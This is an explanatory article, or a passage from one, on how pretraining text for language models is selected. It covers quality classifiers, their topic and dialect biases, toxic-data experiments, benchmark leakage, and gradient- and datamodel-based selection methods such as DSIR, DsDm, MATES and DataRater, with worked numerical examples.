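Stricter filtering can also lower scores on some benchmarks. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) compared FineWeb-Edu with a looser version that includes pages graded 2. They trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, 73% of which came from the dataset under test. The model trained on the stricter version scored higher on the harder ARC questions (48.0% to 44.7%) but lower on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test (70.7% to 75.4%). Both models averaged 53.2% over ten tasks,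 so whether the stricter filter helps depends on which of those tasks a developer cares about.

Grades out of five are coarse, and choosing the better of two texts is often easier than grading each one. In *QuRating*, Wettig and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of texts on four criteria: writing style, required expertise, facts and trivia, and educational value. They then trained a small model to score each text so that text A beats text B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)), where s_A and s_B are their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

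Wettig and colleagues found that drawing texts at random, with higher odds for higher scores, worked better than taking only the top-scoring texts. This is similar to GPT-3's randomised cut-off. Their best model, which had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on text chosen using the educational scores, performed about as well as a model trained on randomly chosen text for 50% more steps.

### Why Nemotron-CC kept more text

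The classifiers used to build DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu discard around 90% of the pages they score. Both datasets still contain many near-copies, because neither team deduplicated across the whole dataset. Su and colleagues, at Nvidia, estimate that DCLM-Baseline has about 1.0 trillion unique tokens and FineWeb-Edu 0.2 trillion. A 15-trillion-token training run like that of Llama 3.1 would require about 15 passes through DCLM-Baseline or 75 through FineWeb-Edu.

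Nemotron-CC combined three classifiers to find more good pages. One was DCLM's, and the other two followed the FineWeb-Edu recipe but used grades from Mistral 8x22B and Nemotron-340B instead of Llama. Each classifier sorts all documents into 20 equal groups, numbered from 0 to 19, and the group number is the document's score. The document's final score is the highest of the three, so one with scores of 6, 11 and 19 goes into the top group.

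The classifiers disagree about which documents are best, so taking the maximum enlarges the top group. If all three chose the same top 5% of documents, the combined top group would hold 5%. If their choices were independent, it would hold 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. In the finished dataset it held 12.6% of the tokens. In a separate check on one snapshot, the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers agreed on only 10% of the documents that at least one of them rated as high quality.

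The team then trained 8-billion-parameter models for a trillion tokens, using the documents that each classifier rated highly in the same 13 snapshots.

| Classifier | Tokens rated high quality | MMLU | Average of nine other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 8% | 55.4 | 59.0 |
| Mistral grades | 9% | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| DCLM | 11% | 56.0 | 58.4 |
| Nemotron grades | 14% | 54.9 | 58.0 |
| Mistral, Nemotron and DCLM combined | 25% | 56.4 | 59.4 |

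The combination has the best averages, but its lead depends on one of the nine tasks, a test of social situations called Social IQA. On that task, the models for DCLM and the Nemotron grades scored around 34%, close to chance, while the others scored about 46%. Without it, DCLM's classifier would average 61.5% and the combination 61.1%. The combination does clearly provide more than twice as much text at about the same quality.

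In the team's trillion-token runs, the model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 53.4% on MMLU, compared with 42.9% for FineWeb-Edu. When the two datasets' classifiers selected from the same snapshots, the results were less than a point apart. Most of the gap between the finished datasets therefore probably comes from other steps, such as text extraction and deduplication.

Su and colleagues found that rules like C4's and Gopher's, together with a perplexity filter, removed 18% of the tokens that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated highly. To recover this text, they exempted highly rated documents from the filters. The MMLU score rose from 54.1% to 57.5%, though the average on other tasks fell from 60.9% to 60.6%.

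The full dataset has 4.4 trillion unique tokens of real text and 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens, which a language model wrote by rephrasing web pages. In a trillion-token training run, it did about as well as DCLM-Baseline, scoring 53.0% on MMLU against 53.4%. Its only advantage at this length was having four times as much unique real text available for longer runs.

A model trained on a smaller, high-quality part of the dataset scored 59.0% on MMLU, 5.6 points above one trained on DCLM-Baseline. The classifiers don't account for all of that gain, because nearly half of this part is synthetic, mostly questions and answers based on good pages, and MMLU consists of questions. In the comparison of classifiers on the same snapshots, the combined classifiers beat DCLM's classifier by only 0.4 points on MMLU.

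The team also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC. It scored 70.3% on MMLU, compared with 65.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, but its average over ten tasks was only slightly higher, at 64.7% compared with 64.2%. These results show that the dataset can support a long training run, but they don't isolate the effect of the filter because the two models differ in more than their web text.

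### Classifiers in other languages

Teams now routinely reuse each other's classifiers. Infosys used separate public classifiers for general text, mathematics and code when building Mify-Coder, a programming model described in *State-of-the-Art Small Language Coder Model* (2025). But most such classifiers were built for English, and many languages have too little trusted text to train a good one.

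Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, tried to get around this with XLM-RoBERTa, a model that gives similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings in different languages. They trained a small neural network to separate the embeddings of trusted documents from those of random pages in FineWeb2, the multilingual counterpart of FineWeb. Then they trained 1-billion-parameter language models on 103 billion tokens of the selected text. A classifier trained on one language raised average accuracy by 1.7 points in Chinese and 1.2 in Spanish compared with using no classifier, while one trained on many languages raised it by 2.1 and 2.2 points.

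Part of this gain may be circular. The reference set included questions from multilingual versions of MMLU and from INCLUDE, another exam collection, and the team also evaluated the models on versions of both. DCLM's rules forbid using test questions this way. But accuracy also rose on tests outside the reference set, for example from 50.1% to 53.1% on Spanish HellaSwag.

A classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic selected French text that produced a better model than text selected by a French classifier. Turki and colleagues suggest that the embeddings may represent quality similarly across languages, but they can't rule out the simpler explanation that the classifier recognised formatting common to the trusted documents in every language.

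Filtering is least practical for languages with little text. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arabic appears on only about 0.6% of the pages in recent Common Crawl releases. When Turki and colleagues kept 10% of their Arabic text, they had to repeat the remaining text ten times to fill the training run. In the other languages, they used each token at most twice.

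### Fluent text and leaked test questions

*GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to look for good writing instead of educational value. Llama-3.1-70B first labeled 500,000 French and English documents as low, medium or high quality, based on accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness. A small classifier trained on those labels then marked 1.9 trillion of 4.7 trillion English tokens as high quality. In short runs, 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on the top-scoring 10% of the English text did about as well on five benchmarks as those trained on FineWeb-Edu.

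The team then trained models with up to 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. These models did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size. But when another language model judged how well each model continued ordinary passages, the versions trained mainly on the filtered text tended to do better in both languages. The models compared also differed in their training methods and other data, so the classifier may not explain either result.

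Test questions often leak onto the web, and Godey and colleagues found that quality classifiers tend to give pages containing them very high scores. A strict filter could therefore increase the share of leaked questions in the training data and inflate benchmark gains. The DCLM team had checked for this by removing from DCLM-Baseline any text that matched MMLU questions and answers, then training again. The MMLU score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%. A search for exact matches would miss reworded questions, but an experiment by Godey and colleagues suggests that leaks have a limited effect. They deliberately trained a version of their model on benchmark test sets, and even when these made up 75% of the mix, it only moderately outperformed other open models.

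## What kind of text do quality classifiers keep and discard?

A quality classifier learns to distinguish a small reference set of trusted documents from ordinary web pages, but the pages it selects often don't resemble the reference set. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained on strictly filtered text can even predict the reference set worse than one trained on unfiltered web text.

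### Ranking by a ratio

The training examples for a classifier usually come half from the reference set and half from the pool. A classifier that separates the two as well as possible gives a document x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_pool(x))

where p_ref(x) is the probability of drawing x from the reference set and p_pool(x) is the probability of drawing it from the pool. Dividing top and bottom by p_pool(x) gives s = r/(1 + r), where r is the ratio p_ref(x)/p_pool(x). The ranking therefore depends only on how much commoner a document is in the reference set than on the web.

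Suppose the reference set is a collection of simple explanations. Document A is a chatty forum reply and document B is a tidy step-by-step answer. (Real probabilities are far smaller than these, but only the ratio matters.)

| Document | Probability under the reference set | Probability under the pool | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.005 | 2 | 0.67 |

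A is twice as likely as B under the reference set, but B ranks higher because A is even more typical of the web. A cut-off of 0.5 would keep B and discard A.

The pool therefore affects the ranking as much as the reference set does. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examines a classifier trained like DCLM's, with RefinedWeb pages as the bad examples. Many well-written, news-like texts scored close to 0%, apparently because RefinedWeb contains a lot of similar text. Some nonsensical scripts scored close to 100%.

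Developers can also change the ranking by choosing different bad examples. Turki and colleagues replaced random web pages with fluent but unhelpful ones, which a first classifier had placed between the 50th and 75th percentiles. This led to better models in French and Spanish.

A classifier can also learn irrelevant differences between its good and bad examples. Nait Saada and colleagues trained one using OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, as the good examples. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than those in the team's web pool, and the classifier favoured short pages. The bias disappeared only when the team used shorter documents from the pool as the bad examples.

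### Better benchmark scores, worse prediction

Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on text from RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens. They tried five reference sets: OpenOrca, DCLM's mix of instructions and explanations, the knowledge-rich text in KnowledgePile, a collection of mathematical web pages, and the questions in ARC-Easy, a school science test. They varied the retention rate for each set, then measured the models' accuracy on ARC-Easy and their loss on the reference set. They always kept enough text to avoid repeating any.

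Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter, except with the mathematical reference set, where very strict filtering lowered it, probably because the selected pages were too specialised. But the loss on the reference set fell at first and then rose again for every set except ARC-Easy. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters gave a higher loss than no filter.

If a model had learned its training text perfectly, its loss on the reference set would be the reference set's own unpredictability plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the training text's distribution is from the reference set's. The filter doesn't change the reference set's unpredictability, so a loss that rises with stricter filtering suggests that the selected text is moving away from the reference set.

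In the example with A and B, if the filter keeps 10% of the pool, B's probability in the selected text rises to 0.005/0.1 = 0.05, five times its probability in the reference set, while A's falls to zero. A model trained on this text is trained on many step-by-step answers but no chatty replies, even though chatty replies make up more of the reference set.

To test this explanation, the team divided the documents in KnowledgePile into ten equal groups by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the loss on the highest-scoring group fell steadily, while the loss on the lowest-scoring group rose sharply. Averaging the losses over all ten groups gives the U-curve. Further training on the highest-scoring group alone improved a 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the ARC-Easy benchmark, while the same amount of training on all of KnowledgePile did not.

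The team also tried a method that actually imitates the reference set. It sorts documents into clusters by meaning, then samples from the pool so that each cluster makes up the same share of the sample as of the reference set. With OpenOrca as the reference set, this method gave a lower loss on OpenOrca than the classifier did, but worse accuracy on ARC-Easy. With ARC-Easy as the reference set, it also gave better accuracy on ARC-Easy than the classifier did.

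Nait Saada and colleagues argue that text selected by a classifier can be better training data than the reference set itself, even when the reference set is large enough to train on. They first used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the pool, which served as a new, very large reference set. They then trained a second classifier on that set and selected the top 1%. A model trained on the 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the 20%.

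However, the "reference set" in that comparison was itself filtered web text, so the result may only show that a stricter filter beats a looser one, as the earlier accuracy curves would suggest. It doesn't show that filtered web pages beat a large collection of hand-picked documents.

The team also applied a stricter test of whether the scores reflect quality. Clean text is easier to learn from, so a model trained on it might predict even messy text better than a model trained on the messy text. This mostly held when the team made text messy by shuffling the tokens in some documents, but not for classifier scores. Models trained on text with middling scores predicted the top-scoring 5% better than models trained on that 5%, possibly because the middling text was more varied.

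Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filtering helps mainly by removing bad text, rather than by finding a tiny "golden" subset. Their accuracy curves count slightly against this view, since the models mostly continued to improve as the team kept less text.

### When a filter is too strict

In other experiments, strict filtering clearly harmed models. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* tested filters that favoured text like the pages shared on Reddit and discarded between 41% and 93% of documents. As the filter became stricter, the average accuracy of models with 1.3 billion parameters on 13 tasks rose at first and then fell.

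The paper attributes the fall to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. A document's score depends partly on its usefulness and partly on accidents, such as using words that are popular on Reddit. Suppose the score is the sum of the two, and they vary independently, each following the same bell curve. A document that scores 4 points above the mean is then, on average, only 2 points above the mean in usefulness.

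That alone would make strict filtering less beneficial, but it wouldn't make the models worse, because higher-scoring documents would still be more useful on average. The filter must also have removed text that was important for training the models, and a second experiment suggests that it removed whole kinds of text. The paper used another classifier to find documents resembling books. Their share should have grown if the filter favoured good writing in general, but it stayed about level until the filter was discarding roughly 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear even earlier.

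The best level of strictness differed between tasks and may not apply to other classifiers. DCLM's classifier, for example, worked best at its strictest setting.

### Whose writing the filters remove

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, and used that page to identify each site's topic and, where possible, its creator's occupation and country. They then ran ten common filters on another page from each site.

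Some of the classifiers acted largely as topic filters. One trained on pages linked from Reddit gave especially high scores to pages by game developers. Keeping only the top-scoring 10% of all pages would keep 43% of those by game developers, while removing only the lowest-scoring 10% would remove 31% of those by home inspectors. A classifier trained on Wikipedia favoured pages by sopranos, conductors and composers.

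Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower. Every filter scored individuals' pages higher than organisations' pages, although the team had expected the opposite because organisations can pay for editors. Filters meant only to identify English tended to give low scores to pages from Asia, partly because many of those pages mix English with another language.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's quality classifier and ran it on 910,000 articles from US high-school newspapers. Articles from schools in wealthier, more educated or more urban areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. A doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of about 1 percentage point in the average score, as was a 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree. Together, the school and neighbourhood factors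 explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Topic could matter much more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than pieces about food.

The scores also had little to do with other ideas of good writing. Articles from unreliable news outlets scored as well as those from reliable ones. For essays from an English-language exam, the exam question predicted the classifier's score far better than the examiner's grade did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning novels and non-fiction, and even lower than fan fiction.

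In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on documents in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans use. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove these documents than documents in the English associated with white Americans. An automatic detector found the variety in about 0.03% of FineWeb's documents but in only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's.

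These figures are rough because the detector makes many mistakes. Native speakers who checked documents it had flagged in C4 found features of the variety in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names, so some of what the filters removed was probably junk.

### Toxic text

Many pipelines also remove abusive text, on the reasonable assumption that a model will imitate its training text. But earlier experiments by Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that models trained without toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity and at answering most kinds of questions.

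In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing toxic text from the training data makes a model less toxic. They trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 text and added text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan text made up between 0 and 25% of the data, depending on the model.

The models trained with some 4chan text produced more toxic writing at first, but they were easier to correct. One correction was steering, which means finding a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to toxicity and pushing the activations the other way while the model writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100, where lower is better, on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups.

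| Correction | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Further training on demonstrations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Further training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on few examples of toxicity represents it in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so steering the model away from toxicity disturbs those concepts too. In support of this, simple classifiers applied to the models' activations detected toxic text more accurately when the models' training data had included 4chan.

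With steering, toxicity was lowest when toxic text made up about 10% of the training data, and it rose again with larger shares. That figure may not apply to bigger models, since these were trained on at most 26 billion tokens. Strong steering lowered the toxicity score to 2.6 but raised the loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23. Without steering, the added toxic text would make the model more toxic.

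### What the benchmark gains measure

Developers have a reason to use quality classifiers despite their odd preferences, because the classifiers improve benchmark scores. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, confirmed this with billion-parameter models, each trained on 29 billion tokens from the same pool. To find out how much of the gain comes from favouring certain topics and formats, they sorted the pool into 24 topics and 24 formats, copied the mix of topics and formats that each classifier selected, and picked documents at random within each combination.

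| How the team chose the text | Average accuracy on nine tasks | Perplexity on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 51.6% | 12.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 54.2% | 14.7 |
| FineWeb-Edu's mix, random documents | 53.8% | 12.9 |
| DCLM classifier | 55.1% | 14.0 |
| DCLM's mix, random documents | 52.8% | 12.5 |

Copying only the mix of categories each classifier selects recovered 84% of the accuracy gain from FineWeb-Edu's classifier but only 35% of the gain from DCLM's, so DCLM's classifier evidently does more than FineWeb-Edu's to pick out useful documents within a category.

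The best mix of training text depends on the test. Wettig and colleagues used small proxy models to estimate which text would most improve scores on two tests. The best mix for MMLU had much more science and technology, while the best mix for HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, had more pages about home and hobbies and more tutorials, including recipes. A recipe could therefore count as high-quality for HellaSwag and low-quality for MMLU. Filtering with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which helps with MMLU, lowered the HellaSwag score from 57.5% to 56.0%. When the team set the mix to suit both tests and used the classifier only to choose documents within each category, the HellaSwag score rose to 62.5% and the average over all nine tasks rose to 56.2%.

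Leaked test questions may also inflate the gains. To measure how strongly classifiers favour them, Godey and colleagues hid 35 test questions, with their answers, among almost 100,000 web pages. DCLM's classifier ranked all 25 questions from MMLU and GSM8K (a set of mathematics problems) in the top 5%. Keeping only that 5% would make such questions about 20 times as common in the training data as in the original pool. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measures the effect on a model by recomputing its benchmark score with every leaked question marked wrong.

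Even without leaks, the nine tasks cover only part of what people use language models for. In all of them the model chooses between given answers, so they don't test how well it writes. The perplexities in the table show that both classifiers made the models worse at predicting held-out text. Deas and colleagues point out that common benchmarks are also unlikely to contain African American Language, so a developer who judges a filter by these scores alone could remove nearly all African American Language from the training data without noticing.

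## Can text be chosen by its measured effect on a model?

The DCLM team chose the reference set for their quality classifier by comparing benchmark scores, so benchmarks indirectly influenced what counted as good text. Other researchers explicitly choose the tasks or texts a model should handle well, then look for training documents that resemble this target or measurably lower the model's loss on it.

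### Matching the word frequencies of a target

*Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (Xie, Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) describes DSIR, a selection method that takes little compute. A developer supplies a sample of target text, such as biomedical abstracts, and the program draws documents from the pool so that their word frequencies resemble the target's.

The program first splits each document into single words and pairs of neighbouring words. "Alice is eating" gives five items: "Alice", "is", "eating", "Alice is" and "is eating". A hash function assigns each item to one of 10,000 buckets, so the program only has to count buckets instead of every possible word pair. Unrelated items sometimes share a bucket, which adds some noise. The program then compares how common each bucket is in the target and in the pool. Here is an example with three buckets:

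| Bucket | Share of target items | Share of pool items | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

A document's importance weight is the product of its items' ratios. A document with two items in bucket 1 and one in bucket 2 has a weight of 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. One with an item in bucket 2 and two in bucket 3 has a weight of 1 × 0.44 × 0.44, or about 0.2. The program draws documents at random in proportion to their weights, so the first is about 20 times as likely to be drawn as the second. Keeping only the documents with the highest weights would exaggerate whatever distinguishes the target from the web, as quality classifiers do.

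DSIR selected 100 million documents from the Pile in 4.5 hours on a single machine with 96 processor cores. Xie and colleagues used Wikipedia and books as the target and trained small models that fill in missing words. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, these models averaged 82.3%, about 2 points more than with random selection and 2.5 more than with GPT-3's classifier method. Keeping the documents with the highest weights, instead of sampling documents in proportion to their weights, lowered the average by 0.9 points.

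However, the target has to suit the task. When the team continued training an existing model for eight specialised tasks, using the worst target for each task instead of the task's own lowered scores by 6% on average.

DSIR also tends to select short documents, as *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) points out. The logarithm of a document's weight is the sum of the logarithms of its items' ratios. For text from the pool, these logarithms are negative on average, so longer documents tend to get lower weights. In the three-bucket example the average is −0.19, so a typical pool document with 100 items has a log-weight of about −19, and one with 1,000 items has about −190. Dividing the log-weight by the number of items reduces this bias.

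### Ranking documents by similarity to test questions

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses benchmark questions themselves as the target. Its method, benchmark-targeted ranking or BETR, has three steps:

1. Compute embeddings for over 14,000 benchmark questions and a sample of 10 million web documents.
2. For each question, rank the documents by similarity. A document's score is the best rank that any question gives it.
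3. Train a fastText classifier to recognise the top 10% of the sample, then use it to score the whole pool.

Using the best rank worked better than rewarding documents that were moderately close to many questions. Models with 7 billion parameters, trained on 140 billion tokens, averaged 62.2% on ten standard benchmarks with the first method and 58.2% with the second. A page on photosynthesis may be ideal for a few science questions and irrelevant to the rest, so averaging over all the questions would understate its value.

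The team trained more than 500 models and fitted curves of accuracy against compute. When BETR selected text for the ten benchmarks, models trained on that text needed 21% of the compute to match the accuracy of models trained on unfiltered text, a multiplier of 4.7. Compared with DCLM's classifier on the same pool, the multiplier was 1.8. The benefit varied a lot between tasks. On a second pool, Nemotron-CC, the multiplier over unfiltered text was 10.4 for the easier ARC science questions but only 1.8 for WinoGrande, a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to.

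These curves also show how strict the filter should be. The team tried keeping 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of Nemotron-CC's tokens, and found that the best retention rate rose with the compute budget C approximately as

F = 4 × 10^−5 × C^0.25

where F is a percentage. This gives 4% at 10^20 operations, 13% at 10^22 and 22% at 10^23. Among the rates they tested, the best were 3%, 10% and 30% respectively. The last figure is an extrapolation, since the largest models behind the curves used about 6 × 10^21 operations.

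None of these runs had to repeat text, so a shortage of tokens can't explain why larger models did better with looser filters. The team suggests that larger models can learn more from noisy but varied text. The formula assumes that model size and training length grow together in the compute-optimal way. When the team trained for longer without changing the model size, the best retention rate rose much more slowly.

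### Estimating the effect of one training step

A document can resemble the target without helping the model. Calculus gives a more direct estimate of whether it will help. A model's gradient on a document is a list of numbers, one per parameter, each giving how fast the loss on that document rises as the parameter increases. Training on document z changes the parameters by −η∇ℓ(z), where ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient on z and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. If the step is small enough, the loss L on the target text changes by approximately

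ΔL ≈ −η ∇L · ∇ℓ(z)

The dot product multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. Suppose a model has two parameters, its gradient on the target is (0.4, −0.2), and the learning rate is 0.1.

| Document | Gradient | Dot product with target gradient | Predicted change in target loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, −0.1) | 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22 | −0.022 |
| B | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.04 − 0.04 = 0 | 0 |
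| C | (−0.3, 0.4) | −0.12 − 0.08 = −0.20 | +0.020 |
| D | (1.0, 0.4) | 0.40 − 0.08 = 0.32 | −0.032 |

Training on A makes the model better at the target task, training on B makes no difference, and training on C makes it worse. D helps the most because its gradient is larger, even though the direction of that gradient matches the target's less closely than A's does. LESS, a method designed for instruction data, compares only the directions of the gradients.

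The estimate covers one small step from the model's current state. An older tool, the influence function, instead estimates what would happen if a document had slightly more weight in training and the model then settled at its new lowest loss. It multiplies by the inverse of the Hessian, a table of how each entry of the gradient changes with each parameter:

Influence of z = −∇Lᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

For a model with 125 million parameters, the Hessian H has about 1.6 × 10^16 entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

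Even ordinary gradients take a lot of compute if a developer needs one for every document in the pool. In *MATES*, Yu, Das and Xiong (2024) tried LESS on C4 for a model with 410 million parameters. Selecting the data took 38 times as much compute as training the model, and average accuracy rose from 44.5% to 44.6%.

### Predicting the loss from the choice of examples

*DsDm* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) estimates how each example affects the loss at the end of training. It uses a datamodel, a formula that predicts a model's loss on the target from the list of examples in its training set. The formula is linear, so each example has a fixed weight and the predicted loss depends on the sum of the weights of the examples included. If three examples have weights of −0.03, 0.01 and −0.02, the pair with the lowest predicted loss is the first and third. Likewise, the best million examples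 are the million with the lowest weights.

The team estimated the weights with an approximation called TRAK, because the obvious method, training thousands of models on random subsets and fitting a regression to their losses, would take far too much computation. TRAK treats a trained network's output as a linear function of its parameters, which turns the problem into a regression on gradients. It compresses each gradient to 16,384 numbers while roughly preserving dot products. The team trained four proxy models with 125 million parameters each and computed gradients for all 217 million chunks of C4.

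They selected text to improve performance on three tasks: predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA), answering questions about Wikipedia articles (SQuAD) and answering *Jeopardy!* quiz questions. They then trained larger models on the selected text and tested them on 15 other benchmarks.

| Training data | Parameters | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.3 billion | 36.3% |
| GPT-3-style classifier | 1.3 billion | 35.6% |
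| DSIR | 1.3 billion | 35.2% |
| DsDm | 1.3 billion | 38.3% |
| Random, with twice the compute | 1.8 billion | 38.3% |

DsDm did as well as random selection did with twice the compute, while the two methods based on similarity did slightly worse than random selection. Those two used Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as their target, but aiming them at DsDm's three tasks instead didn't help. DsDm's gains were mostly on tasks related to those three. Accuracy on questions about news articles rose from 7.5% to 15.6%, while accuracy on HellaSwag fell from 44.9% to 42.3%.

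Engstrom and colleagues count 1.2 billion passes through a proxy model to select the data, each on a chunk of 1,024 tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 9 × 10^20 operations, compared with 2 × 10^20 to train the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Doubling the training compute would have taken fewer operations than the selection did. The selection saves compute only if developers reuse it, as the team expects, or train larger models. If the twofold gain persisted at larger sizes, selection would save compute for a single model above about 3 billion parameters.

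The text DsDm selected often looked useless to a human reader. For SQuAD, the chunks it ranked highest included a sofa advert that posed a question and a dictionary entry for "adventurer" followed by lines of near-identical nonsense. DSIR picked well-written passages on Bible translation and Soviet wartime government. Some of the chunks DsDm ranked lowest contained questions and answers, yet a model trained on the lowest-ranked chunks did much worse than one trained on random text.

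A linear datamodel can't represent interactions between examples. If a helpful page appears twice, the datamodel counts its full benefit twice, although the second copy probably adds less than the first.

### Updating the scores during training

Yu and colleagues argue in MATES that a fixed score also misses changes during training, because documents that help a model early may not help it later. To measure a document's effect, they train the current model on it for one step and record how much the loss on LAMBADA falls. They collected about 160,000 of these measurements during a 50,000-step training run. They then train a small model to predict the measurements, use it to score the whole pool, and sample the next batch of training data, with higher-scoring documents more likely to be chosen. They repeat the procedure every 10,000 steps.

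Among 80,000 documents sampled from C4 and ranked by their measured effect on a model, a Wikipedia passage about American football was near the top after 20,000 training steps but only about 23,000th after 30,000. The correlation between documents' scores and later measurements stayed below 0.5 when the scores were never updated, and reached about 0.7 when they were.

The next table compares MATES with other methods on C4. Every model was trained on 25 billion tokens. Compute includes selection and training, in units of 10^19 operations, and accuracy is the average over nine tasks.

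| Method | Accuracy, 410 million parameters | Compute | Accuracy, 1 billion parameters | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.5% | 6.4 | 46.4% | 17.7 |
| DSIR | 44.3% | 6.4 | 46.3% | 17.7 |
| LESS | 44.6% | 246.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| DsDm | 44.9% | 10.7 | 46.7% | 22.0 |
| QuRating | 45.2% | 26.4 | 46.9% | 37.7 |
| SemDeDup | 45.2% | 7.8 | 47.1% | 19.1 |
| MATES | 45.8% | 8.1 | 47.5% | 20.0 |

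MATES came first at both model sizes. At a billion parameters, it reached the final accuracy of random selection with 43% of the compute. A gain of 1.1 points corresponds to such a large saving because accuracy rises very slowly at this stage of training.

The differences between methods are small. The limited number of test questions makes each average uncertain by roughly half a point, and variation between training runs adds to that. SemDeDup, which only removes pages with similar meanings and has no target, came within half a point of MATES on the model with a billion parameters and within 0.6 on the one with 410 million. C4 had already been filtered by cleaning rules, which may have left less for the other methods to improve.

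### Using models that already exist

In *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (2024), Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto found a way to select data without training proxy models. They took 90 public language models with known benchmark scores and measured each model's loss on pages from 9,841 websites. If models that do well on a benchmark tend to have a low loss on a site, the method treats that site as useful training data for the benchmark.

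Suppose three models score 70%, 60% and 50% on a benchmark. Their losses on site P are 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, which puts them in the same order as on the benchmark. Their losses on site Q are 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8, so the worst model predicts that site best. For each pair of models, the method takes the difference between their ranks on the site, counting it as positive if the model with the better benchmark score has the lower loss and negative if it has the higher loss. The site's score is the sum of these differences, so P gets 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 and Q gets 1 − 1 − 2 = −2. The method takes all the text from the highest-scoring sites until it has enough, then trains a fastText classifier on that text to select individual pages.

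The team first tested the method with 160-million-parameter models on eight benchmarks, four of them in languages other than English. Its average rank among seven selection methods was 1.75, compared with 3.75 for random selection and 4.5 for DSIR. DCLM's classifier ranked slightly better, at 1.375, but only after the team filtered the text by hand for the language of each test.

Thrush and colleagues then announced a second set of experiments in advance, to guard against reporting only the successes. With models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, their method beat DCLM's classifier on DCLM's raw pool, and its advantage increased with model size. It gave no benefit on a pool that DCLM's filters had already cleaned. In that pool, every site's correlation was between 0.23 and 0.33, so the method had little basis for choosing between sites.

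The evidence that the method works comes from the training runs. The correlations don't prove that training on a site causes better scores, because the public models differ in size, design and data, and their developers often don't disclose what text they used.

### Training a model to rate text

*DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to rate documents by how much they speed up another model's learning. The rater has 50 million parameters and gives each document in a training batch a weight. A 400-million-parameter language model takes two training steps on the weighted batch, and the program measures its loss on held-out text. The program then uses calculus to work backwards through both steps and find how a slight change in each weight would change the loss. For a single step, this is the dot-product estimate again, so the rater should raise the weight of documents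 whose gradients match the gradient on the held-out text.

The held-out text came from the same dataset as the training text, so the rater was not tuned to a benchmark. It learned to give low scores to garbled characters, scanning errors and irrelevant content. The team then used the rater to discard the lowest-scoring documents and trained models with up to a billion parameters on the rest.

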